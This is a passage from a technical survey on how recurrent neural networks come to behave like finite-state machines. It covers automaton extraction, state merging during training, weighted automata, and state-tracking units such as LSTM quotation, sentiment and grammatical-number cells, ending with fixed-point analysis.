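One reply to the objection is to test the extracted machine on strings that were not used in the extraction, especially longer ones. Two automata with $m$ and $n$ states that accept different languages must disagree on some string of at most $m + n - 2$ symbols. A finite test could therefore show whether the machine and the network accept the same language if a researcher knew how many distinguishable states the network had, but this number is usually unknown. Agreement on much longer strings makes an undetected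 difference less likely but does not rule it out.

Another reply is to change the partition. For the parity network, dividing each unit's range into any number of equal intervals from 2 to 100 produces the same three groups, because the vectors stay within 0.008 of their corners. The fading unit, by contrast, gains a state with each added interval. K-means alone does not reveal this difference, because it returns $k$ clusters whether or not the data contain any. The researcher has to vary $k$ and check whether the minimised machine stays the same.

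The conflicts in Weiss and colleagues' method are a more direct reply, because the network's behaviour determines where the boundaries go. For the fading unit with its cut-off at 0.707, a thorough search would keep finding conflicts and the automaton would keep growing, but a real search has a time limit and could stop before finding the next conflict.

### Networks trained to have discrete states

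Researchers can also avoid choosing a partition by training the network so that its units take only a few values. *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2020) adds noise to the sum inside each tanh unit, in proportion to the unit's previous value. An inactive unit therefore receives almost no noise. The tanh function is nearly flat for sums far from zero, so noise hardly changes the output of a unit near +1 or −1, but it does change the output of units with intermediate values. Training also penalises large weights, which silences units that the task does not need.

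They tested this on the Tomita grammars, seven regular languages that Tomita defined in 1982. Researchers have used them to test extraction since the early 1990s. The networks had ten recurrent units and classified every test string correctly. On the sixth grammar, where the difference between the numbers of *a*s and *b*s must be a multiple of 3, one network had only four active units. Their values were always +1 or −1 over a test string of 50,000 symbols. Four such units allow at most 16 patterns, so each pattern can serve as a state without any clustering.

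A network with discrete units can still yield a finite-state machine that is hard to read. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained a simple network to add two binary numbers digit by digit, three units remained active. One held the carry, one held the carry from the previous step, and one computed the exclusive-or part of the sum. In base 10, ten units remained active. One still held the carry, but the others had no clear meaning, and the extracted automaton was too complex to print.

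The cause was that the network's output depended on the hidden state alone, which makes it a Moore machine, so the hidden state had to encode the digit to be written as well as the carry. In base 10 this requires 20 states, one for each combination of digit and carry. Oliva and Lago-Fernández then added a feedforward layer that received both the hidden state and the current input. This let the network work as a Mealy machine, which needs only two states, "carry" and "no carry", in any base. Two recurrent units remained active, and the feedforward layer computed the digit. The number of states in an extracted machine therefore depends on where the network computes its output as well as on the task.

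### Decoding the states of a known automaton

When researchers choose the language, they can compare the network with the true automaton. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this for about 500 randomly generated regular expressions, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They trained a separate recurrent network to recognise each language, using 1,000 strings, half of them in the language. To make the other half difficult, they swapped characters in valid strings until the strings became invalid, or shuffled all the characters of a valid string.

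They then ran the strings through the network and the minimal automaton together and trained a decoder to predict the automaton's state from the hidden vector. A linear decoder separates the states with flat boundaries, while a non-linear one can use curved ones. They tested two linear and two non-linear types and found no statistically significant difference in performance. None was very accurate at recovering the full set of states, and accuracy fell as the automata grew.

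Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks represented groups of automaton states instead of single states. To test this, they tried merging every pair of states, kept the merger that gave the decoder the highest accuracy, and repeated the process until two groups were left. Merging always makes decoding easier, and with a single group the decoder would be right every time, so they compared their mergers with random ones. With their mergers, the decoder reached 90% accuracy after a smaller share of the states had been merged.

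They also measured whether the decoder respected transitions. They decoded the current hidden vector, looked up which group the automaton would move to on the next symbol, and checked whether the decoder assigned the network's next vector to that group. A few mergers were usually enough for high accuracy on this test too.

The merged states often had something in common. In a language of simple email addresses, the first mergers joined two states that both read a run of letters from *a* to *d*, but at different places in the address. In a language of dates, they joined states that stood for the same position in the string.

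Any two states of a minimal automaton differ on some continuation, so a network that had completely lost the distinction between two merged states would misclassify at least one string. The networks may have made such errors, since Michalenko and colleagues required only a threshold accuracy. Alternatively, the distinction may have survived in a form that the decoders missed. The failure of the non-linear decoders makes this less likely, but feeding each network the continuations that separate two merged states would test it directly. Even accurate decoding does not show that the network uses the decoded information, so probes need controls.

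### How states merge during training

Van Rossem and Saxe asked how a finite-state machine arises. They trained a simple network with 100 ReLU units on the parity of every binary string of up to ten symbols. The trained network also solved strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

They extracted an automaton after each pass through the training data. They treated two strings as leading to the same state if their hidden vectors were closer than 1% of the standard deviation of all the vectors. At the start, the small random weights gave only a few states with arbitrary outputs. The automaton then grew into a tree with a separate state for every training string, so the network had in effect memorised the answers. Around when the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the error on long strings fell suddenly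 for all lengths at once.

Van Rossem and Saxe use continuity to explain why training merges states even when separate ones already give the right answers. Suppose two strings lead to nearby hidden vectors and should give the same output, but only the first string's output is correct. Moving the second string's vector towards the first corrects its output, since nearby vectors give similar outputs. Gradient descent, which changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error fastest, can therefore pull the vectors together.

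To make this precise, they model two nearby vectors whose correct outputs agree after every continuation in the training data. Let $d$ be the initial distance between the vectors, $N$ the number of continuations, and $g$ the average squared slope of the predicted output along the line between the vectors. Let $\kappa$ be the speed at which the hidden vectors learn, relative to the speed at which the mapping from vectors to outputs learns. For such a pair, their solution for the squared distance at the end of training reduces to

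$$\max(0,\; d^2 - \kappa N g)$$

The vectors merge completely if $\kappa N g$ exceeds $d^2$, that is, if they start close together, share many continuations and lie where the output changes steeply. If the correct outputs differ after even one continuation, the final distance stays above zero. In the trained parity network, all 103,460 merged pairs had identical future outputs.

The model also accounts for which states merge. With small initial weights, each step multiplies the distance between vectors by some factor $G$ below 1, so longer strings start out closer together. The condition for merging becomes roughly

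$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

where $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the design of the network. If $G$ is 0.5, each extra symbol in the shorter string doubles the right-hand side. Mergers should therefore appear only above a certain string length, and the experiment confirmed this.

As a result, many short strings keep their own states. The final automaton had far more than the two states that parity needs, but Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state machine. A researcher who counts clusters in a trained network should expect this redundancy even when the network has learned the task perfectly.

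The same condition requires enough training data and small enough initial weights. When van Rossem and Saxe varied both, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50%, which is chance, to 100% at a sharp boundary. The networks at chance had a tree of memorised answers, while those at 100% had a finite-state machine. Every network fitted its training set, so training error could not distinguish the two kinds.

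The simple model does not explain the early tree phase, because in that model matching pairs approach each other from the start. The network applies the same recurrent weights once per symbol, so changing them moves the vectors of long strings more than those of short ones. If one vector in a pair moves faster than the other, the two can drift apart before they merge. Consistent with this explanation, initial separation was more common among pairs of strings with very different lengths.

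Van Rossem and Saxe found that the average distance between vectors never decreased during training, which ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the whole space was shrinking until distances fell below the fixed threshold. They found similar behaviour with tanh units and on random automata of up to seven states. Their theory covers only two vectors at a time and omits the weight sharing across strings, so it identifies one cause of merging but does not describe the whole of training.

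In 2022, Merrill and Tsilivis had found the same compression while extracting automata. They built a tree of training strings and merged those with similar hidden vectors. Extraction worked better if training had continued after the network learned its language perfectly, and they attributed the improvement to a more compact set of hidden states.

### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton gives each string a number instead of a verdict. It has a start vector $\alpha$, a matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol and an output vector $\beta$. Reading a symbol multiplies the current vector by the symbol's matrix, and the value of a string is the product of $\beta$ with the final vector. For a parity automaton that gives 1 to strings with an odd number of 1s and 0 to all others, one solution is

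$$\alpha = \begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad \beta = \begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix},\quad A_0 = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad A_1 = \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

A 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and a 1 swaps its two coordinates. This form is easier to compare with a recurrent network than a table is, because the state is already a vector.

A researcher can learn such an automaton from a table called a Hankel matrix. It has one row for each beginning of a string and one column for each ending, and each entry is the value of the string they form. For parity, the rows for all beginnings with an even number of 1s are identical, as are the rows for all beginnings with an odd number. The matrix therefore has rank 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two rows, so a weighted automaton for parity needs two dimensions. Spectral learning factorises the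 matrix to obtain the automaton's vectors and matrices.

*Automata in Space*, an independent study by Llarena (2024), used weighted automata as a reference for recurrent networks trained on three tasks: parity, whether a string contains at least one 1, and whether it contains no 0s. The networks had at most three hidden dimensions and learned from all strings of up to 12 symbols. They made no errors on a test sample of 100 strings of 19 to 24 symbols.

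The vectors of the weighted automata moved between exactly as many points as the finite automaton has states. The GRUs, LSTMs and simple networks often visited more points, but all the points for one state lay in the region that gave the correct output. When Llarena removed the last non-linear function before the output, the points that gave the same output fell on a line.

Llarena concludes that a complete explanation of how these networks solve the task does not have to assign a meaning to any single unit. For example, one of the weighted automata, trained by gradient descent, has a start vector of about (0.67, −0.38). Reading a 1 changes the vector to about (0.81, 0.42), and reading another 1 changes it back. None of these numbers has a meaning on its own, but applying the matrix for 1 twice returns every vector to its original value, so the matrix acts as a switch between two states.

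A single unit can still carry information. In the example, the second coordinate is negative for "even" and positive for "odd", so an observer could read the parity from it alone, even though the matrix explains the switching without reference to this fact. Llarena also says that a complete theory would have to explain why units appear to have specialised roles.

The comparison is also limited because Llarena counts two hidden vectors as the same state if they give the same output now, whereas the usual definition also requires them to give the same outputs after any further input. The two definitions agree for these three tasks because each minimal automaton has only one accepting and one rejecting state. But for a machine that accepts a string only when its number of 1s is a multiple of 3, Llarena's criterion would merge the two rejecting states, even though another 1 leads to acceptance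 from only one of them.

### Extraction from networks that read natural language

No true automaton is available for natural-language tasks, and their large vocabularies leave most transitions unobserved. In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extracted weighted automata from two LSTMs. One LSTM sorted news titles into seven topics with 81% accuracy, and the other recognised toxic comments with 90% accuracy.

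Wei and colleagues define states by clustering the network's output probabilities after each word, using 40 clusters for the news titles and 20 for the comments. For each word, they count how often the network moves from one cluster to another and turn the counts into a matrix of transition probabilities. The news data contain 20,317 different words but only about 206,000 words in total, and they estimate that half of the vocabulary occurs no more than about twice. Most rows of most matrices would therefore be empty.

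They tried several ways of filling the gaps and measured how often the automaton and the LSTM chose the same label on test data. Each of the last two rows keeps the improvements of the rows above it:

| Treatment of unobserved transitions | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the row at zero | 26% | 57% |
| Make all next states equally likely | 60% | 86% |
| Borrow from similar states, or stay in the same state | 80% | 91% |
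| Also give every word some chance of leaving the state unchanged | 82% | 92% |
| Also run the LSTM on altered sentences to observe more transitions | 84% | 94% |

The final automaton's predictions still differed from the LSTM's on about one news title in six. This may be partly because the automaton clusters outputs instead of hidden vectors, so two sentence beginnings that suggest the same topic share a state even if the next word should affect them differently. The chance of staying in the same state preserves some context, but the effect fades quickly. For news titles, this chance is set to 40%, which gives the current word a weight of 60% and the word three positions earlier a weight of about 4%.

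The transition rules of such an automaton are also difficult to interpret, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. With 40 states and 20,317 words, its matrices have more than 32 million entries. Instead of interpreting the rules directly, the researchers use each word's matrix to describe how the LSTM treats that word. Words with similar matrices have similar effects on the classification, even if their ordinary meanings differ.

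Hou and Zhou obtained a more readable result on sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as positive or negative. They clustered the hidden vectors themselves and found that words causing the same transition usually expressed the same sentiment. The words leading to the accepting state were mainly positive, and those leading to the rejecting state were mainly negative. This is consistent with a network that tracks the sentiment so far and updates it when it processes an emotive word, which may require only a handful of states.

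### From state tables to programs

A state table can be too long to understand, even when a short rule generates it. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues describe MIPS, a system that converts small recurrent networks into Python programs. It first searches for the smallest network that can learn a task and simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes. It then looks for a way to encode the hidden vectors as integers or bits, which turns the network into a finite table. Finally, it searches for a formula that reproduces the table. For parity, the table has four rows, and the formula sets the new state to the exclusive or of the old state and the input.

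Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 algorithmic tasks that a recurrent network could learn, and it found a correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4, which received examples of each task instead of a trained network, solved 30. The comparison is dated because language models have since become much better at programming. But MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed, and it obtained those programs from the networks' weights and hidden states, without any human-written code to learn from.

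## Single units that behave like small state machines in language models

Extraction describes the hidden state as a whole. Between 2015 and 2019, several research groups looked instead for single units that track a state on their own. They worked mostly with LSTMs, then a standard design for language models, which read text and predict the next character or word.

### Four conditions for a state-like unit

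A unit behaves like a small state machine if it meets four conditions:

1. Separation: its values fall into a few ranges, with gaps between them.
2. Holding: it stays in its range while the network reads inputs that should not change the state.
3. Switching: particular inputs move it to another range, and the new range depends only on the old range and the input.
4. Use: if an experimenter moves the unit to another range, the network behaves as it would in the other state.

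Observation is enough to check separation, holding and switching, but use requires an intervention.

As an invented example, suppose that a network reads the text *a "hi" b* one character at a time, and that one of its units takes these values:

| Character read | Value | State |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.94 | outside |
| space | −0.95 | outside |
| " | 0.88 | inside |
| h | 0.93 | inside |
| i | 0.91 | inside |
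| " | −0.86 | outside |
| space | −0.93 | outside |
| b | −0.95 | outside |

Every value is either below −0.8 or above 0.8, so the two ranges are separate. Letters and spaces leave the unit in its range, and quotation marks move it to the other one. The transition table is:

| Current state | Next state on a quotation mark | Next state on any other character |
|---|---|---|
| outside | inside | outside |
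| inside | outside | inside |

A unit that tracks whether the text is inside a quotation acts as the parity machine, with quotation marks in place of 1s. Because the same mark opens and closes a quotation, the unit has to reverse its state at every mark. An LSTM unit can do this alone, but an ordinary tanh unit cannot. A latch would also be enough if other units distinguished opening marks from closing ones, for example by whether a space comes before the mark.

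Eight characters are too few to identify which state machine the unit implements. A unit that switched on at any quotation mark after a space, and off again three characters later, would give the same trace. A longer quotation would distinguish them. Speech that runs over several paragraphs can also help, because in printed English it often has an opening mark at the start of each paragraph but a closing mark only at the end. A unit that reverses at every mark would wrongly be off throughout the second paragraph, whereas a latch that sets on opening marks would correctly stay on.

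To test whether the network uses the unit, an experimenter could set the unit to 0.9 after the final *b*. The network should then predict text as if a quotation were open, and the next quotation mark should return the unit to the low range. If nothing changes, either the network does not use the unit or other units hold the same state.

### Quotation marks and line length

Karpathy and colleagues trained networks on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the Linux source code (6.2 million). They found the quotation cells by colouring each character of a text according to the value of one memory cell. Other cells switched on inside comments and strings, or inside the parentheses of an "if" statement.

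One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training traced errors back through only 100. Training therefore never directly linked a closing mark to an opening mark more than 100 characters earlier. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. A latch would generalise this way, because its next step does not depend on how long it has been in its current state.

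A cell needs a forget gate of about 0.9995 to keep 90% of a stored value for 230 characters, unless input from other units refreshes the value. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, but that cut-off is too low to identify a long memory, since a cell with a forget gate of 0.9 loses most of the value within 20 characters.

The quotation cell appears to meet the conditions of separation, holding and switching in the published examples. Karpathy and colleagues did not report how often the cell was right across the whole text. They also did not change its value, so they did not test whether the network uses the cell.

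"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" gives evidence that an LSTM as a whole tracks structure such as matching braces. On the Linux code, the LSTM gave correct closing braces a higher probability than a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. Its advantage grew with the distance back to the matching opening brace, up to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. Many cells together could produce this advantage, so it does not show that any one of the interpretable cells is responsible.

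The line-length cell, by contrast, has a graded value. It starts high after a line break and falls a little with each character until the next break, about 70 characters later in *War and Peace*. Because its value changes with every character, it doesn't settle into separate ranges. A finite-state machine would need about 70 states to do the same job, one for each position in the line, and the cell's values at neighbouring positions are almost the same. Another cell is also graded, responding more strongly the deeper the code is indented.

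*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) notes that it is hard to draw firm or quantitative conclusions from inspecting cells by eye, and that this method becomes less useful as networks grow.

### A sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte of text, without sentiment labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's final memory values to sort reviews into positive and negative. The classifier gave one unit an unusually large weight.

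A cut-off on the sentiment unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues conclude that the unit represents almost all the information about sentiment that the network keeps. The small difference shows that the other units add little to this one, but they may still carry the same information, since even an exact copy of the sentiment unit would add nothing. Training a classifier on the other 4,095 units alone would test this.

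The unit's final values formed two clearly separate peaks, one for positive and one for negative reviews. This looks like a two-state memory, but the peaks may come partly from the data, since the IMDB reviews are strongly polarised. A unit that measured sentiment on a continuous scale would also have two peaks if nearly every review were very positive or very negative. Mixed reviews would better test whether the unit has two distinct states.

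Within a review, the unit follows the sentiment of the current passage, and its value can change several times. Radford and colleagues found that their representation worked less well on whole documents than on sentences, and they suggest that the representation mainly reflects the last few sentences. So the unit does not keep one value until the end of the text, and no fixed set of inputs switches it.

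There is stronger evidence that the network uses the unit. Radford and colleagues had the network write reviews while they fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. The positive setting produced text such as "Best hammock ever!", while the negative one produced complaints about broken products. Some reviews written under the negative setting also contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contain over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They present samples but no success rate. Fixing the unit at every step shows that its value affects the output, but not that a value set once would persist.

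The sentiment unit in Radford's network is closer to a graded variable than to a two-state switch. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained several kinds of recurrent network directly on sentiment labels and found that the whole hidden state moves along a line of near-fixed points, which can store a graded value. They remark that most single units in such networks have no clear interpretation. It is not known why Radford's network concentrated sentiment in one unit, but Radford and colleagues suggest that LSTM gates may encourage this because they multiply each coordinate separately.

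### Units for grammatical number

The most detailed study of single units concerns subject-verb agreement. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to be singular because "boy" is, even though the nearest noun is plural. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. They gave it the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the incorrect one.

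They began with knockouts instead of readable activity. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test on generated sentences, with 600 for each combination of structure and number. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, had by far the clearest effects. This table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where the knockout reduced accuracy by less than 10%:

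| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |

The network relies on unit 988 to make verbs agree with singular subjects and on unit 776 for plural ones. When the subject and the other noun differ in number, removing the relevant unit reduces agreement accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. Removing either unit has little effect on short sentences.

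Lakretz and colleagues then worked out how an LSTM unit could store the number and compared this solution with the actual gates. For the singular unit and the sentence "the boy near the cars greets", the ideal values are:

| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Memory cell | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 (clears the old value) | 1 (admits the new value) | singular | any |
| near | 1 | 0 | singular | any |
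| the | 1 | 0 | singular | any |
| cars | 1 | 0 | singular | 1 (releases the value) |

The output gate has to open at "cars" because the network predicts the verb at that step. The input gate has to stay shut at the same step, or "cars" would overwrite the stored number.

The measured gate values, averaged over the sentences of each type, closely followed this pattern. The input gate of unit 988 opened for singular subjects and that of unit 776 for plural ones. The only exception was that the input gates fully closed one step later than expected. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number. Each unit's output weights also fit the pattern, with opposite signs for singular and plural verbs.

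The pair can be described as a memory with three states: no number, singular and plural. Each unit takes a negative value when it stores its number, and the connections between the units are positive. An active unit therefore pushes the other's input and forget gates towards zero. This blocks new content from entering the other unit and clears what it held, so the pair is unlikely to store both numbers at once.

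These units need a signal for whether the current word falls between a subject and its verb, as well as the noun itself, because "cars" should set the plural unit when it is the subject but not when it follows "near". Lakretz and colleagues looked for this signal with a regression that used all the units to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. They chose the words so that this number did not simply increase with position in the sentence. The regression explained 85% of the variance on held-out data, and a few units had exceptionally large weights.

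One of these, unit 1150, rises between the main subject and its verb and drops immediately after the verb, even when another verb comes in between, as in a sentence with a relative clause. Its connections to the number units are among the most extreme in the network. Its weights to their forget gates are 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16 and 7 standard deviations below. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates open and the input gates shut, so the number units keep their stored values. When it turns negative after the verb, the number units can take in new values.

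*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) likewise says that the syntax units may signal when to store and release grammatical number. The pair of number units can store only one number at a time, so a second long-distance agreement nested inside the first would need somewhere else to store its number.

The causal evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. Knocking out all the syntax units together impaired agreement across an intervening noun more than knocking out random sets of the same size, although in one condition the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.052). But units 776 and 988 were the only ones that, when removed individually, consistently brought accuracy to around chance on the difficult sentences. The evidence that unit 1150 is the controller therefore comes mainly from its activity and its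 weights. A direct test would be to force its activity negative in the middle of a sentence and check whether the number units then take on the number of the next noun.

Other units also store number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. The classifier worked for several steps, but its predictions reversed around the second noun because these units encode the number of the most recent noun. Ten such short-range units had output weights like those of 776 and 988. Knocking out all ten impaired performance on short sentences, which explains why removing only 776 or 988 did not. When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always encoded the correct number, so the errors may come from the short-range units.

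Units 776 and 988 meet the criteria for holding and switching state, as long as the input includes the syntactic signal as well as the word. The published curves are averages, so they show that the experimental conditions differ but not whether a gap separates the individual values. The knockouts show that the network relies on each unit for one grammatical number, but setting a unit to zero erases the state rather than replacing it with another. The evidence would be stronger if writing "plural" into the two units after a singular subject made the network predict the plural verb "greet".

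### Units that count

Trained LSTMs also develop units that count. Gers and Schmidhuber reported this in 2001 for languages such as $a^nb^n$, and *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) describes their network's cells counting up and down at particular places in a string. Weiss and colleagues identified two counting cells among the ten in the LSTM they trained on $a^nb^nc^n$, which is the number that counter machine theory requires. The corresponding GRU had no clear counting units.

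In these languages, the count changes direction only once or twice. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) used balanced parentheses, such as (())(), where the count can rise and fall any number of times. After each symbol, the network had to predict which symbols could come next. An opening parenthesis is always possible, but a closing one is possible only if the count is above zero.

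The networks were trained on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 52 to 100. An LSTM with three units made no errors in nine of ten runs and misjudged one string out of 5,000 in the tenth. The median accuracy was 84% for the GRU and 7% for the simple network.

An LSTM with a single hidden unit also learned the task. The value of its memory cell rises at each opening parenthesis and falls at each closing one. No other part of the network can carry information from one step to the next, so correct predictions must depend on this unit, and no separate experiment is needed to show that the network uses it.

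Suzgun and colleagues also used strings that mixed six kinds of bracket, each balanced separately. A string such as ([)] is allowed, so six independent counters are enough. In one trained network with eight units, six memory cells closely followed the six counts. A cell that counts round brackets has to hold its value while the network processes square ones, so these cells met the conditions for holding and switching. When brackets had to nest properly, so that ([)] was wrong, the network also had to store their order. Even the best LSTM then got 1.46% of the long strings right.

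A latch always has two ranges, but a counter needs a new one for every additional level of depth. Correct answers on a finite test can't distinguish a counter from a large enough finite-state machine. For example, a balanced string of 100 symbols is never more than 50 levels deep, so a finite-state machine with 51 depth states and an error state could also have given every correct answer. The evidence for a counter is the regular steps in the cell's value and its performance at depths beyond those in training.

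Dave and colleagues, whose counters for $a^nb^nc^n$ tended to collapse, also trained two-unit LSTMs on balanced parentheses, which averaged only 83% accuracy. Their task was harder than the one Suzgun and colleagues used because the test strings were longer, many of the incorrect strings were only a few edits away from a balanced one, and the network received one label per string instead of a target after every symbol.

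### Whether readable units matter

A researcher who looks through hundreds of units and publishes the clearest examples may give a misleading picture of the network. The readable units may be rare, and they may also be unimportant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether readable units are important, using three networks that classify images. They measured how selective each unit is for one class of image:

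$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, while one that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

They then removed the units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the damage. In a larger network trained on photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity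 with mutual information, which also picks out units that carry information about several classes.

Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the same photographs. The five that generalised best lost less accuracy when units were knocked out than the five that generalised worst. Networks that had memorised random labels were especially sensitive to these knockouts. Heavy dependence on a few units could therefore be a sign of memorisation.

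None of the three networks was recurrent, and Morcos and colleagues leave open whether their results for class selectivity extend to selectivity for other features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites evidence that they may not. It reports that in one set of image classifiers, removing units that respond strongly to edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective units.

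Redundancy is another difficulty. If two units hold the same state, the network may work normally after losing one of them and fail only after losing both. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes experiments in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity is beneficial, while removing them one at a time did not. The short-range number units are an example from a recurrent network, since their effect became clear only when Lakretz and colleagues removed them as a group.

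Averaging over all inputs can also hide a specialised unit. Lakretz and colleagues found that removing unit 988 had little effect on performance across a collection of natural sentences, but reduced accuracy to chance when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun. The number units do not seem to result from memorisation, because they improve performance on sentences that the researchers generated for the test.

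A knockout shows what a trained network depends on, but not whether the network could have learned another solution. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from the results that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes impairs them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, finds that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the training data. A selective unit could therefore help a network learn but matter less afterwards.

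The objection applies more strongly to some LSTM studies than others, depending on how researchers chose the units. It is most serious for the quotation cell, which Karpathy and colleagues selected by eye and did not test. Radford and colleagues chose the sentiment unit because it was useful to a classifier, then showed that it affects the generated text. The objection is weakest for units 776 and 988, because Lakretz and colleagues removed each unit in turn and examined the activity of these two only after finding that the network depended on them. Even so, these are only two important units out of 1,300, and most of the network remains unexplained.

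### Newer recurrent models

More recent work often analyses the whole hidden state. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes this approach for networks that classify text, where the evidence for each category corresponds to a position in a low-dimensional space.

The four conditions also apply to single units in newer recurrent language models, but the form of the update rule changes what to expect. Many state-space models, such as Mamba, use linear units. A simple version is

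$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

where $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and the current input to the layer determines both $a_t$ and $b_t$. Such a unit can work as a latch. With $a_t = 1$ and $b_t = 0$ it holds its value, and with $a_t = 0$ it takes the value of $b_t$, which can be +1 for "set" and −1 for "reset". Like the LSTM's memory cell, it does not correct errors by itself.

However, if every quotation mark produces the same $a_t$ and $b_t$, the unit cannot reverse its state at each mark, for the same reason that a tanh unit with a positive recurrent weight cannot compute parity. An earlier layer would first have to distinguish opening marks from closing ones. A researcher studying such a model should therefore expect a quotation unit to be a latch with separate set and reset signals, and should look for the units that supply those signals as well as the latch.

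## How continuous dynamics produce discrete states

A recurrent network's hidden state moves through a continuous space, so the network behaves like a finite-state machine only if its dynamics keep the hidden state near one place until something moves it to another. Extraction methods find clusters that show where the hidden state goes, but not why it stays there or how it leaves.

### Finding the points where a network rests

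Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced what has become a standard way to answer these questions. Their method searches for hidden states that barely change from one moment to the next. They wrote it for networks that run in continuous time. For a network that works in steps, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, gives the quantity to minimise as

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

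where $F$ is the trained update rule and $x$ is an input that stays constant. This is half the squared distance that the hidden state moves in one step, so it is zero only at a fixed point. The analysis has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on typical inputs and sample some of the hidden states it visits.
2. Starting from each sampled state, adjust $h$ to make $q$ as small as possible. The weights do not change.
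3. Keep the results where $q$ is practically zero as fixed points, and those where it is small as slow points.
4. At each point, calculate the Jacobian, the matrix whose entries $\partial F_i / \partial h_j$ give the effect of a small change in unit $j$ on the next value of unit $i$.
5. Find the eigenvalues of this matrix. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ belongs to a direction in which one step multiplies a small deviation by $\lambda$.

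A deviation shrinks if the size of $\lambda$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If every eigenvalue is below 1 in size, the fixed point is an attractor. If some are above 1 and others below, it is a saddle, which draws the hidden state in from some directions and pushes it away in others. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state rotates around the point. (In continuous time, the test is whether the real part of each eigenvalue is below 0.)

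For the single tanh latch described earlier, the Jacobian is the slope of the update rule, which is above 1 at 0 and below 1 at ±0.96. Two such latches side by side have nine fixed points. Four are attractors, where both units are at ±0.96. The fixed point at (0, 0) is unstable in both directions. The other four, such as (0, 0.96), are saddles, where one unit is at its unstable point and the other is at a stable one. Each saddle lies between two attractors that differ in one bit.

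Minimising $q$ finds both attractors and saddles. Running a network until it settles finds its attractors but almost never its saddles, because the activity moves away from saddles.

Slow points matter because a network's state can nearly stop changing even where there is no fixed point. Suppose the single latch receives a constant total input of 0.54, just above the limit of 0.53 at which its low state disappears. A unit that starts at −0.96 now rises to the high state, but near −0.71 it moves by only about 0.004 per step, so it takes about 40 steps to reach 0. Over ten steps, an observer could easily mistake this slow drift for a stored value. Sussillo and Barak point out that few realistic tasks need unlimited memory, so a slow point may be enough for a trained network.

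### Eight memories and the saddles between them

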